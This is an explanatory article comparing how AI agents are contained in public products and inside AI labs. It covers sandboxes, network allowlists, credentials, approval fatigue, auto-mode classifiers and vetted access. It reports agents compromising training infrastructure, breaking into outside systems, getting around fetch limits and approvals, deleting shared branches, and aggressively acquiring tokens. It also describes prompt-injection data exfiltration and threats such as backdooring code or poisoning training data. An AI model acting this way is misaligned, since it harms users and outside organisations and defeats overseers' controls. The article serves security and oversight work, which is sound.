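# AI agents inside labs and in public products: network permissions, monitoring and who bears the risk

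## What are internal and public deployment of an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line, a browser or other software. The companies, or labs, that develop the most capable models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, sell agents to customers and also use agents in their own research and engineering. The same underlying model may be used in both settings. The damage an agent can do depends on the files and machines it can reach and on the safeguards around it, which usually differ a good deal between the two settings.

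### One task and what an agent needs for it

Suppose a company runs a website for train tickets, and some customers see the wrong departure day. A programmer asks a coding agent to fix the fault. The agent's model only produces text. A program around the model reads that text, runs any command it contains and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next command. In this way, the agent searches the project's files, finds a line that ignores time zones, rewrites it and runs the project's tests. One test fails because a code library is missing, so the agent downloads the library from a public collection on the internet. Once the tests pass, it uploads the corrected code to the server where the company keeps its programs.

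The agent needed four kinds of access to make the repair. It had to read and change files, use tools (here a command line and the test program), and connect over the network to the public library collection and the company's code server. To upload to the code server, it also needed a *credential*, which is a password, key or token that lets its holder use a system. This much access is ordinary for such a job. Gomes and McPeak, writing for Cursor, a company that makes a coding agent, note that agents on a programmer's own machine often run near files and credentials and can reach production systems, the live systems that serve customers. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) points out that the abilities that make a coding agent useful also extend the reach of its mistakes.

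A *sandbox* is an isolated computing environment meant to limit what the code or agent inside it can reach. According to Exame, Anthropic designed Claude Code, its coding agent, with one boundary for files and directories and another for network connections. The surrounding infrastructure enforces both, so they do not depend solely on the model following a written instruction.

*Egress* is network traffic that leaves an environment for other systems or the internet. A common way to restrict it is an *allowlist*, a list of the only destinations or actions that the environment permits. For the ticket repair, the list would need two entries. According to Anthropic's documentation, as reported by Exame, permission to connect covers a destination as a whole, including operations the company never intended to allow. If the agent may contact the code server to upload a correction, the allowlist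 does not stop it from uploading anything else there.

*Standing access* is permission that an account holds all the time, whether or not its current task needs it. If the agent uses the programmer's everyday login, and that login also opens the live bookings database, the agent can reach the database even while making an unrelated repair. The *blast radius* is the most damage an agent could do with the access it has. If the agent instead has a token that works for one project and expires in an hour, the worst case is roughly one spoiled project, which the company can restore from an earlier copy. With the everyday login, the worst case includes every customer's booking, even if the request, the model and the chance of a mistake are the same. The estimate should also cover subagents, which are other copies of the model that work in parallel. Anthropic reports that agents in Claude Code increasingly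 hand off parts of a task to them.

### Inside the lab and outside it

*Public deployment* means making an AI system available to customers or the general public, through a product or a programming interface (a channel through which a customer's software sends requests to the model). The ticket company's agent is an example, because the company uses a model built by a lab to work on its own files.

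*Internal deployment* is the use of an AI system to do real work only within the organisation that developed it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines a system as internally deployed when the developer makes it available exclusively for the developer's own access or use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) adds that the system must already be performing tasks and generating value, which excludes tools that are still in development and not yet operational.

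The words "only" and "exclusively" in these definitions could mislead, since a lab may also sell a model that it uses internally. Stix and colleagues define a system to include a model's weights (the numbers set by training) and the prompts and databases around it. A lab's private setup of a public model can therefore be a separate, internal system. Kwon and Casper give the example of Claude Code, which a company like Anthropic can configure to access its own private code and infrastructure.

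Other internal systems have no public version. METR, an independent AI safety research organisation, spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's internal research and reported in November 2026 on unreleased models codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Their training finished between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic staff who used the most capable model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. These self-estimates are weak evidence of productivity, but good evidence that staff were using the model for real work before any customer could.

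If the ticket repair took place inside a lab, the fault might be in the program that schedules experiments. The agent would need the same four kinds of access as before, but the files would be the lab's own code, and one of the tools might be able to start a training run on the lab's computers.

### Vetted access, evaluations and training runs

The first of three settings similar to these two is *vetted access*, in which a lab releases a model with reduced safeguards to outside users it has checked. *Safeguards* here means refusal training, usage limits and classifiers, which are smaller automated systems that label a model's inputs, outputs or actions as allowed or not. The *International AI Safety Report*, as quoted by Stix and colleagues, divides external deployment into release to the public and release to private customers. Vetted access is a form of private release. The model may be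 closer to what the lab's own staff use, but the agent ordinarily works on the customer's systems and has no access to the lab's.

An *evaluation* is a test of a model, and the agent's work in it is used only for scoring. For example, evaluators might build a copy of the ticket website, plant a fault in it and score whether the agent finds the fault.

In a *training run*, the lab is still making the model. Much agent training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, receives a reward for success, and changes so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. To learn program repair this way, a model has to open files and run tests many times, which it does in sandboxes on computers that the lab runs or rents.

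An agent in a test or a training run does no work for the lab's staff, so neither setting is internal deployment in the sense above. The agent still issues real commands to real machines, some of which belong to the lab. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that on July 20 the company temporarily shut down the container service it used for training (a container is a common kind of sandbox) after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then restored the service with significant additional restrictions. Other machines may belong to outsiders. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed in July 2026 that Claude models under test had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations.

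Published accounts often do not clearly separate these settings. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers both tests and staff use and sorts the cases by behaviour, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website or using URL-shortening services to get around limits in Claude's web-fetching tool. The category alone does not show whether a case came from an employee's work or an evaluator's test. This matters because an evaluator may deliberately ask for an attack, or remove safeguards to see what the bare model does, and the rate of bad behaviour under those conditions is poor evidence of the rate in daily work.

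Other documents distinguish more carefully between training, internal deployment and public release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers harm from internal and external usage under separate headings, and it separates the sandboxing of training and evaluations from that of internal deployments. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed legislation that would require companies to assess a new model's risks before they begin training it or deploying it internally. Regulators could block either step, as well as a commercial release.

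Some cases do not fit under a single heading, because one setting can contain another. Anthropic's staff increasingly use Claude to run experiments, generate training data and automate evaluations, according to Rai's summary of the company's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. An employee's internally deployed agent might therefore launch a test in which a second agent acts. If the first agent configures the sandbox badly and the second escapes, the event belongs to both the internal deployment and the test.

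### How the two main settings compare

Kwon and Casper compare internal deployment with external deployment, by which they mean making a system available to customers or the public. The table below summarizes their comparison. In the table, a system prompt is a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's request, and a "helpful-only" model is a version that its developer designed to comply with any request.

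| | External deployment | Internal deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Refusal training, content filters and usage restrictions | Fewer safeguards, with "helpful-only" models in some uses; the system may run code, launch training runs and write to experimental code |
| Access | Metered and logged, through defined interfaces with limited permissions; anonymous users | Staff may change system prompts, behavioural guidelines and connected tools; AI systems may call on other AI systems with little human oversight |
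| Applications | Services to customers at arm's length, with little access to sensitive data or the company's infrastructure | High-stakes work such as AI research, business strategy and analysis of detailed user data |
| Visibility | User reports, outside researchers, the press and competitors all produce information | Outsiders learn only what the company chooses to disclose |
| Accountability | Public scrutiny often leads companies to fix problems that become visible | No outside check, although internal choices shape later public systems |

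*Comparison condensed from Kwon and Casper.*

They also contrast how quickly public and internal systems change. A public product tends to have stable versions, because customers build on it and complain when it changes. A lab can retrain, reconnect and copy an internal system continuously, so there is no natural point to stop and assess it. Much of their paper is about how this affects regulation.

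The comparison is a general description, and individual labs may not fit it. Kwon and Casper therefore qualify their claims, writing that internal systems "often" operate with reduced safeguards and that internal access "in some cases" lets staff reconfigure the system. Stronger claims would have been hard to support. Stix and colleagues wrote in 2025 that labs plausibly used their internal systems with minimal scrutiny and incomplete guardrails, but that there was no public evidence either way.

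The table's "anonymous users" entry is wrong for vetted access, where the lab has checked who the users are. The limited permissions in the external column concern only the developer's own servers and data, not how much of the customer's property a public agent can reach. That may be a great deal on a programmer's laptop, as Gomes and McPeak observe, so a public agent can do a lot of damage to its user even if it can do very little to the lab that made it.

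The visibility row has become somewhat outdated since January 2026. Anthropic gave METR access for its investigation, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to publish figures on their internal use. Outsiders now have more information than before, but the companies still decide what to share, as Kwon and Casper describe.

### The scale of internal use

All the available figures come from the labs themselves. Anthropic counted about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the platform as the company's "most-used" one, which implies that the count excludes agents on other platforms. The agents in the count made more than a billion decisions that month. If their number held steady throughout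 August, that is about 45 decisions an hour per agent, far more than any employee could read and approve one at a time.

OpenAI measures running time instead. By mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours as a workday. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the humans' total working time. The median researcher by agent usage used more than $600 of computation a day at the prices customers pay, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers, and says the measurements cover most but not all usage.

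eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* sensibly treats the 3.1 figure as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands to agents. It doesn't show how many researchers those agents could replace, because an agent that runs for eight hours adds a workday to the total whether or not it finishes anything. In addition, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still involved at least one human intervention.

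According to Anthropic's securities filing, the value of the company's internal use of Claude, at the prices it charges customers, first exceeded its monthly spending on personnel (excluding stock-based pay) in April 2026. Rai reports that this value grew more than 250-fold between January and September. If Anthropic sells at a margin, list prices overstate what the computation costs it, so the comparison with personnel spending is inexact. Pricing is less likely to explain the growth, unless list prices rose steeply over the same months.

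## What can an agent reach in a public product?

A customer's agent works mostly on the customer's own files, so the company that sells it has to decide how much of the customer's computer and network the agent can reach by default. Anthropic has made this decision differently for three products. Its *How we contain Claude across products* describes all three and several of their failures. Willison (2026), a software blogger, praised the account because sandbox makers rarely document their products well enough for him to know how far to trust them.

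The designs differ mainly because they serve different users. A programmer can usually read a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) and judge whether it is safe to run. Most office workers can't, so asking for their approval protects them very little.

### The temporary container of claude.ai

claude.ai is Anthropic's chat service, but the model behind it can also write and run code. The code runs in a container on Anthropic's servers, and gVisor, a well-established isolation program, separates the container from the machine underneath. The container's files last for one session. The agent cannot see the user's disk, so it cannot reach any passwords or keys on the user's computer either.

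Suppose the programmer at the ticket company pastes the faulty date code into claude.ai. The agent can correct and test it in the container, but the programmer has to copy the result back into the project. The agent can do little damage to the user, but also little of the job. Anthropic carries more of the risk because the container shares infrastructure with other customers' sessions. Most of its security work before launch therefore went into protecting its own systems and keeping customers apart. Anthropic's account does not give the container's default network setting.

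### The sandbox in Claude Code

Claude Code runs on the programmer's own machine, where it can reach files, the command line and the network. At launch it could read files freely but had to ask before each write, shell command or network connection. Within weeks, Anthropic saw users paying less attention to these requests. It then added a sandbox that the operating system enforces. Inside the sandbox, the agent can still read files, but it can write only in the project's folder and has no network access unless someone grants it. Most steps no longer needed permission, so the number of permission requests fell by 84%.

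Programmers often keep cloud keys in ordinary files in their home folder. An agent with general read permission can open those files, so the network block has to stop it from sending the keys anywhere. The user can lift that block. A process outside the sandbox decides whether to enforce the limits for each command, and Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive planted instruction or a tired user's click can lead that process to run a command without the limits.

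Not every user works inside the sandbox. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the sandbox and a setting that turns off all permission checks as the two ways to avoid constant prompts. The sandbox is safer but takes more upkeep, because each new capability needs configuring. In the ticket repair, even downloading the missing library would require an exception.

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that let an attacker's code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a programmer downloaded a project whose settings file contained a command. Claude Code read the file at startup and ran the command before asking whether the programmer trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making the program wait for the answer before it reads such files.

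### The virtual machine of Claude Cowork

Claude Cowork does general office work on the user's desktop computer. Its code runs in a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system and files. The virtual machine can access the folder the user selects and Claude's settings folder, but nothing else on the computer. The user's credentials stay in the computer's password store. The virtual machine receives a session token with limited permissions, which can expire or be cancelled without affecting the user's login.

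In the first version of Cowork, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and no outside process could grant exceptions. This made Cowork unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic therefore moved the program that runs the model outside but still runs code inside. It considers the loss of security minimal, because the virtual machine still controls the files and network available to that code. Anthropic also moved out the local connectors, small programs that link the agent to other software on the computer. It now treats them like any other software the user installs, so the virtual machine's limits do not apply to them.

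Users widen Cowork's access mainly through the folder they choose. They can let the agent read the folder, read and write to it, or write without deleting, and a company's administrators can restrict which folders are available. A user who selects their entire documents folder, rather than just a folder of meeting notes, puts all of those documents at risk and loses much of the benefit of the virtual machine.

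Connectors to outside services extend an agent's reach in any of these designs, but they also bring in text that nobody has checked. Even a well-built connector to a code-hosting site can deliver a project description in which an attacker has planted instructions. Remote services can also change after the user approves them. Anthropic recommends trying unfamiliar ones on fake data first and limiting what each can do, for example by letting an agent read a database but not write to it.

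### Network defaults in OpenAI's Codex

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, comes in a local version and a cloud version. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, both start without network access for the agent. The local version runs in a sandbox that the operating system enforces. It can write only in the project's folder, and it cannot change the version-control records or Codex's own settings there. It must ask before writing outside that folder or running a command that needs the network.

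The cloud version runs each job in two phases, inside a container that OpenAI manages. A setup script first installs the software the project needs, with full internet access and any secrets the customer has supplied. The system then removes the secrets and disconnects the network before the agent begins. This works well for the ticket repair if the setup script already lists the missing library, but if the agent only discovers halfway through that the library is missing, it can't download it.

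Customers can turn on internet access for a particular cloud environment. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes three starting points: an empty allowlist, a preset list of about 70 domains that programmers commonly need, or the whole internet. Customers can also limit the agent to the kinds of request that normally fetch information, which blocks those that upload or delete it.

Web search is a partial exception to the network block. By default, Codex searches an index that OpenAI maintains and receives stored results instead of live pages. This lowers the risk of *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, but OpenAI still tells users to treat the results as untrusted. A local user can also remove the sandbox and approval prompts with a single option, which OpenAI does not recommend.

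| | Where commands run | Files it can change | Network at the start | How access widens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | Container on Anthropic's servers | Temporary files of one session | Not given in Anthropic's account | Connectors |
| Claude Code, in its sandbox | User's machine | Project folder | Off | User grants an exception |
| Claude Cowork | Virtual machine on the user's computer | Folder the user selects | Allowlist | User adds folders or connectors, within administrators' limits |
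| Codex, local | User's machine | Project folder | Off | User approves a request or changes the settings |
| Codex, cloud | Container that OpenAI manages | Files in the container | Off once setup ends | Customer changes the environment's settings |

*Compiled from the documentation of Anthropic and OpenAI.*

The two companies' coding agents thus have similar defaults. Users can relax the defaults in both, so what an agent can reach depends a good deal on how carefully people grant permission.

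### Why frequent approvals weaken supervision

In spring 2026, Anthropic found that users approved roughly 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the high rate does not prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks, so they are willing to refuse when they stop to read.

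An agent may ask for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day. Reading each request takes time, and approving it unread nearly always turns out fine, so users get into the habit of clicking "yes". The rare dangerous command appears in the same kind of box as all the others, and they may approve it without reading it.

Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous command when asked to approve it. The 1,053 participants were paid professional testers who worked on a coding project without knowing which behaviour the study measured. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of an approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with repeated approval wearing down attention.

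The testers had nothing of their own at risk, and an engineer responsible for a live bookings database might be more careful. Anthropic also published the study to support a change to its product. Still, customers' Claude Code settings are consistent with the study's findings. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost any program. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. If a company relies on prompts for oversight, its staff may have turned them off.

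Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. This may be a better use of attention than judging every command in isolation, but it requires users to notice when the agent is going astray. Anthropic expects that to become harder as agents write more complicated commands and work in groups.

### How auto mode decides, and how often it fails

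In auto mode, a classifier makes most of these decisions. Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have started in this mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen another default.

The agent can read and search files without the classifier checking first. It can also edit files inside the project's folder, where version control can usually reverse the changes. The classifier checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere. It first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that leans towards blocking, then reasons at greater length only about the actions it has flagged. According to Anthropic, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read. The agent therefore can't argue for an action, and text planted in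 a web page can't reach the classifier directly. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to the user.

Anthropic's figure of about 83% refers to *overeager* actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. For example, one agent was asked to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on a program's code) and began deleting branches on the shared server. The figure comes from 52 real cases, of which the classifier missed about nine (17%). With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample includes only actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed.

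In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), for example, has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefit outweighed the other errors it introduced. The classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees.

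In the study of paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. The testers caught only six that auto mode missed, so adding their review to auto mode would have made almost no difference. These commands were plainly dangerous, but overeager actions are often ambiguous. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences between their tasks may explain part of the gap.

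BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a less favourable result, from a stress test with 128 scenarios about routine maintenance, such as restarting a service or cancelling a job. Auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions. Based on the figures, 51 of the 115 misses appear never to have reached the classifier, because auto mode allows that kind of action without checking. The scenarios deliberately varied how clearly the user had specified the task, and another Claude model did much of the labelling, with some human verification. The 81% is therefore a poor guide to ordinary use, but it suggests that performance depends heavily on the mix of tasks, and that exempting whole categories of action from checks lets dangerous actions through.

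Anthropic does not present auto mode as a replacement for a sandbox or for careful human review of important systems. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the company's newer model could sometimes get past approvals and auto mode's classifiers in testing. Codex has a similar automated reviewer that a user or administrator can select. It considers only requests that would otherwise need approval, such as those to leave the sandbox, so the sandbox still limits everything else.

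### Why an allowed domain grants every function reachable there

An address on an allowlist can still be an unsafe place to send data, as Anthropic learned from an outside report about Cowork. Cowork's allowlist included the address of Anthropic's API because the product must contact the model to work. That address also accepts file uploads to any Anthropic customer's account.

An attacker could exploit this by getting a malicious file into the folder the user had selected. The file contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and used the attacker's key to upload them. The program that checked outgoing traffic let the files through because their destination was approved, so the attacker got the data without breaching the virtual machine.

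Anthropic now says that adding a domain to an allowlist grants the agent every function it can reach there. Its fix narrows that access with a checkpoint inside the virtual machine, which passes requests to Anthropic's API only if they carry the session's own token, so the attacker's key no longer works. The check has to run inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer's software.

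The same reasoning applies to Codex's preset list of common domains, which includes GitHub. Programmers download libraries from GitHub, but anyone with an account can also publish files there. PromptArmor, a security firm, warns in *Configuring Codex securely across every platform and use case* that the preset leaves several ways for data to get out, and that researchers have demonstrated attacks that still work. Restricting the agent to requests that fetch information blocks many of these routes but not all, because the agent can put a secret into the web address it requests, where the site's owner can read it. A company that needs one library could keep its own copy and leave GitHub off the list.

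### The credential test of February 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic ran a controlled exercise in which one of its researchers played an attacker. The researcher sent an employee what looked like an ordinary request from a colleague, with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Among routine setup steps, the prompt included instructions to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The employee ran it. When Anthropic reran the prompt, Claude sent out the credentials in 24 of 25 tries.

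Training against prompt injection was of little use in February because the instruction came from the user, whom the model is supposed to obey. Anthropic points out that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same thing. The training teaches a model to distrust instructions in web pages, files and other material it comes across while working, and it has become quite effective. On one outside benchmark, single attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time, and attackers who could adapt over 100 attempts succeeded 5 or 6% of the time.

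Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment would have stopped this attack. If the agent cannot open the credentials file, it cannot send the contents, and if the network blocks the outside address, the agent cannot send the data there, whatever its reasons for trying. As Anthropic describes it, Claude Code's sandbox provides only the network protection by default. An employee persuaded to paste in a prompt might also be persuaded to approve a connection, so a limit that the user cannot waive protects better against this attack than one that depends on the user's consent.

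Under a rule added since then, auto mode's classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to outside destinations, even at the user's request. This somewhat complicates Anthropic's conclusion, because the rule does not depend on reading the user's intent and so might have stopped the February prompt. However, the classifier must still recognise the action, and in an earlier test it missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send out data. The user can also switch to another mode, so the rule is useful alongside a network block but is a weak replacement for one.

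### What vetted access changes

Sandboxes and allowlists limit what an agent can reach, while vetted access loosens some of the safeguards on the kinds of work it will do.

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released on September 1, 2026, are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, while Mythos 5.1 is limited to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Fable 5.1 will look for weaknesses in software, but if a user asks it to write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a weakness) or to test a system by attacking it, Anthropic's safeguards pass the request to one of the company's Opus models. The safeguards also redirect requests for research and development in the life sciences. Anthropic said in June that the safeguards for Fable 5, the first model in the series, came into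 play in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

Security teams apply for Mythos through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, and life scientists apply through a separate programme that Anthropic runs with the US government. Approved scientists get safeguards designed for professional research, but the other restrictions still apply. At launch, only certain US organisations had access to Mythos 5.1. By late November the current models were Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, again two versions of one model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, users of Mythos models must by default let the company keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring, although some customers with existing privacy agreements are exempt.

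OpenAI's Daybreak programme has had two tiers, Blue and Red, since the company's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced them in August. GPT-6 Astra is available with standard safeguards or, for approved customers, with fewer refusals of security work. Daybreak Blue is meant for defensive tasks such as analysing malicious software, and usually keeps Astra's standard safeguards. Daybreak Red covers authorised attacks on a customer's own systems and reduces Astra's refusals. According to OpenAI, the current rules also let a Blue user access the less restricted Astra if their organisation has Red approval.

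Normally, only businesses and other organisations can get Red. Individuals can apply for Blue, but OpenAI requires them to be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and sign in with a physical security key. Approval is not automatic. Even after approval, an administrator has to enable Daybreak for the right people or projects, and the reduced refusals must be on for each request that needs them. Customers may use them only on systems they own or have permission to test, and may not build them into products for their own customers.

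GPT-6 Cyber is a separate model within Daybreak Red, and an organisation needs further approval and a verified security setup to use it. OpenAI built its previous specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, on the general model GPT-5.6 Sol and designed it to refuse less, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. The new model differs from general models in more than refusals, because OpenAI trained it to find exploitable weaknesses while staying within the scope that researchers set, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*. OpenAI claims that it outperforms Astra on most security tasks even when Astra does not refuse, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), which cites CyberScoop.

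Some security researchers object that the limits on Daybreak Blue put defenders at a disadvantage, because attackers can download open-weight models and remove their guardrails. The objection is fair for tasks that open models already do well, but weaker for tasks that only the most capable restricted models can do, because removing a less capable model's guardrails doesn't enable it to do them.

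Vetting customers does not protect them from being tricked. The employee in Anthropic's February test was a legitimate user and would presumably have passed an identity check. A similar prompt could work against a vetted security team if it runs its agent on a machine with broad network access and readable credentials, and its agent would have fewer restrictions on attacking other systems.

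## Why can the same model do more harm inside a lab?

Vetted access loosens one control for customers who work on their own systems, but inside a lab several controls may be loose at once. The lab may have reduced the safeguards, the model may be newer than any the public can use, its credentials may give it access to very valuable systems, and staff may let it run with little supervision. Most of the documented cases come from Anthropic, partly because it publishes more about its own failures than other labs do, so this is not evidence that its practices are worse.

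### Reduced safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. They are the same model with different safeguards, as are the 5.1 versions that followed. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 scored far higher than an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, on skills such as writing exploits. Fable 5 passes security work to Opus 4.8 and scored about the same as that model, so Fable 5 customers in effect get the older model for these tasks.

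Labs sometimes reduce safeguards, for example to measure how well a model can attack computer systems. For this reason, the Claude models that gained access to three outside organisations' systems were running without their security safeguards. Anthropic later wrote that the safeguards in its products, including those in auto mode, would have added a layer of defence. Auto mode misses some dangerous actions, so that layer would have made the break-ins less likely but not impossible.

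A lab can also lose a safeguard by accident. Anthropic uses outside vendors whose workers talk to its models and rate the answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on any of these conversations. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access, and they produced about 133 million exchanges. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) takes these details from Anthropic's August Risk Report.

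A setting that Anthropic had meant only for internal use turned off the classifiers' blocking and the record of what they would have flagged, so the missing blocking did not show up in the logs. The vendors had vetted the workers, but often without screening that could have stopped even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic worries about. Most of the workers could ask the models whatever they liked.

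After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the workers had written, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams, who shared the platform, had written 757 of them. Another 378 came from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations whose content could have both harmless and harmful uses, but no clear misuse.

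This is fairly good evidence that nothing terrible happened, as long as Sonnet 5 did not miss much. Anthropic adds that most of the conversations were short, while help with a weapon would probably take sustained contact over weeks. The gap is more worrying as evidence about the safeguards. Anthropic concluded that other unknown gaps of the same kind were now more likely, and it changed its rating of the risk in February from "very low" to "low".

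The contractors were outsiders, and no agent did any damage. But an exception intended for internal work had spread to tens of thousands of people, and nobody noticed for eleven months. The lab's own staff could make similar mistakes. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than it intends.

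### Models newer than any on sale

A lab's newest model is not the one its customers have, but customers often get the same model after the lab's staff have used it. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally before giving it to a small group of customers in April 2026, according to its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026).

Anthropic used Model 2 only internally. It disclosed the model in the August Risk Report and said it had no plans to release it. Staff were using both Model 2 and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 is one of the exploratory versions it routinely trains and does not intend to sell. The lack of a release is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for customers.

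Model 2 seems only somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, puts its lead on Anthropic's general capability index at 1.5 points, or about a month of progress at recent rates. The lead is larger on CoBench, which tests whether a model can find the root cause of problems Anthropic's staff have already solved. Model 2 solved 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%.

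CoBench is closer to what the model does inside the lab, so it may be the more useful measure. But Anthropic left out the problems that Mythos Preview solves reliably. This lowers the score of Mythos Preview and probably of Mythos 5, a similar model, so some of Model 2's lead may come from the choice of problems.

Anthropic observes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected ways around restrictions. It described Mythos Preview as apparently its best-aligned release so far, meaning that its behaviour best matched what the company intended, but rated its overall risk higher than that of earlier models. Mythos Preview was more capable and worked more independently, so its rare failures could cause more harm.

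The lab also knows less about a new model. Customers and outside researchers will have found many of a model's faults by the time it has been on sale for six months, but staff start using an internal model without that knowledge. Model 2 had not gone through Anthropic's full set of pre-release tests, according to The Next Web. It was reviewed before internal use, but thezvi notes that such reviews are much shorter than those before a public release. They are mostly discussions among the people responsible, and most of the evidence comes from versions saved earlier in training.

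Anthropic started by using Model 2 only in places with better controls. This is a sensible precaution, and early internal use also gives Anthropic some of the evidence it needs to judge how a model behaves. But it means the model's first real test is on the lab's own staff and systems. As thezvi points out, if internal use poses the greatest danger, the main review should arguably come before it.

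### Credentials that open valuable systems

The agent that repaired the ticket website could at worst have damaged one company's bookings. A lab's systems hold model weights, training data, customer data and the code for future models. Mythos Preview worked on research, model training, security and the safeguards for Anthropic's products. It could use computing resources but had no permission to manage access controls, so it couldn't simply grant itself more access.

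Anthropic wrote that the model had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions that worried the company. These included hiding a backdoor in code, corrupting the data used to train a future model, and copying itself to outside computers. The model's limited access was not enough to rule out any of them, so Anthropic also relied on evidence that the model was unlikely to try and on the chance of catching it if it did.

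Some of these harms have no real equivalent in a customer's project. The ticket company can restore a copy of its code if an agent deletes it, but if an agent corrupts a lab's training data and nobody notices, the next model may learn from that data and the lab may sell that model to all its customers. The harm could also appear long after the session that caused it, which would make the cause hard to find.

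In February 2026, Anthropic reported "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" by Claude Opus 4.6 in an internal pilot, as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. Anthropic attributed the model's misbehaviour to its attempts to finish tasks by any available means. The quoted passage omits the number of cases and what the tokens gave access to, so we can't tell from it how dangerous the behaviour was. An agent that behaves the same way could presumably find more powerful tokens on a lab's machines than on most customers' laptops.

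In April 2026, Anthropic discovered that a few workers at its data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw in a platform to steal an API key. They used it to access models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview for about two weeks, without the biological-weapons classifiers. Anthropic cut off this access within a day of learning about it, and nobody had reached model weights or customer data. An AI agent that found the key could have used it as easily as the workers did.

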